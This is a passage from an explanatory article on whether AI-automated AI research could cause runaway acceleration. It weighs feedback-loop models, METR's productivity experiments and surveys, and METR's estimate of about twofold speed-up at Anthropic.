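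With d = 1.5 and s = 2, the doublings take 8, 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months, and so on. Their total stays below 32 months however many doublings we include, so the model implies unlimited progress within that time, which some physical limit would have to interrupt. If s is 1.2 instead, the doublings take 8, 10, 12.5 and 15.6 months. AI still makes research faster than it would otherwise be, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

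Economists and AI researchers are trying to estimate which case applies. In July 2026, METR published Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham's summary of their work on whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than such economic models suggest. One neglected factor is the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. If a new model takes at least three months to build, there can be at most four generations a year, so infinite growth within the year is impossible. Growth can still be faster than exponential, for instance if the improvement factor squares with each generation, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

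In September 2026, Naam returned to the subject in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, using measurements instead of his N² analogy. He now expects AI to become fully able to improve itself at some point, and progress to be incredibly rapid compared with nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

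Part of his evidence is that AI systems still need a lot of help with research. On internal OpenAI tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. If successes are independent, a chain of ten such tasks would succeed only 22% of the time. In a chart from Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

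Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes further arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that AI research ideas are probably getting harder to find, which corresponds to a value of d above 1. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where AI systems went from useless to superhuman within a few years because computers can check the answers. He calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

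Patel's figure measures work done by one researcher, and that is different from the speed of research. Suppose AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor of s, and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/s).

Speeding up 90% of the work 50-fold makes the whole 8.5 times as fast. Speeding up only half of it makes the whole less than twice as fast, however large the speed-up. Waiting for a training run to finish is part of the work that faster thinking can't shorten. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives another example: AI may soon write all of a laboratory's code, but it may be some time before it can negotiate for a collection of undigitized scientific papers.

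### Estimates of the speed-up

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Most of that evidence is self-reported, and experiments on programmers are a reason to distrust it.

In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported that in a later experiment, AI reduced the time by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first study, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the reduction was 4%, and the interval again included zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by late 2025, and that the true effect could be much larger for the people and tasks that selection effects removed from the experiment.

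Survey estimates are higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and their speed by 3 times. They estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR had tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its staff survey too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

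Counting output can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in a post for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled productivity. The gain can be much smaller than eightfold because when code takes less effort to write, programmers also write code that wasn't worth writing before.

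METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic is better evidence because METR examined internal data for 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Its main result, given in the previous section, was a rate of improvement 1.9 times the rate before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate, on well-defined tasks, is about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain.

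Including unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but he thinks the internal models make that reading untenable. He also reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

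Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. According to The Indian Express, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, overall progress might only be twice as fast, since the formula above gives a factor of 2 when AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast.

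METR's estimate has several weaknesses, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But further automation could make the estimate too low. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has no confidence in this conclusion.

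Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

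If Anthropic's index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and the company's earlier progress matched g = 15, then doubling the rate of progress requires doubling log g, which raises g from 15 to 225. Since METR found no acceleration in the growth of training compute, the yearly gain from algorithms and other methods would have to rise from 3 times to 45 times. METR's estimated speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to a yearly gain from these methods of about 7 to 675 times.

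If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.3-fold a year, and algorithms would have to improve about 12-fold a year to keep g at 15. The central estimate of 45 would be more than enough, while the low estimate of 7 would fall short. But both estimates come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. If researchers, human or artificial, need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume, these gains would shrink once compute growth slowed.
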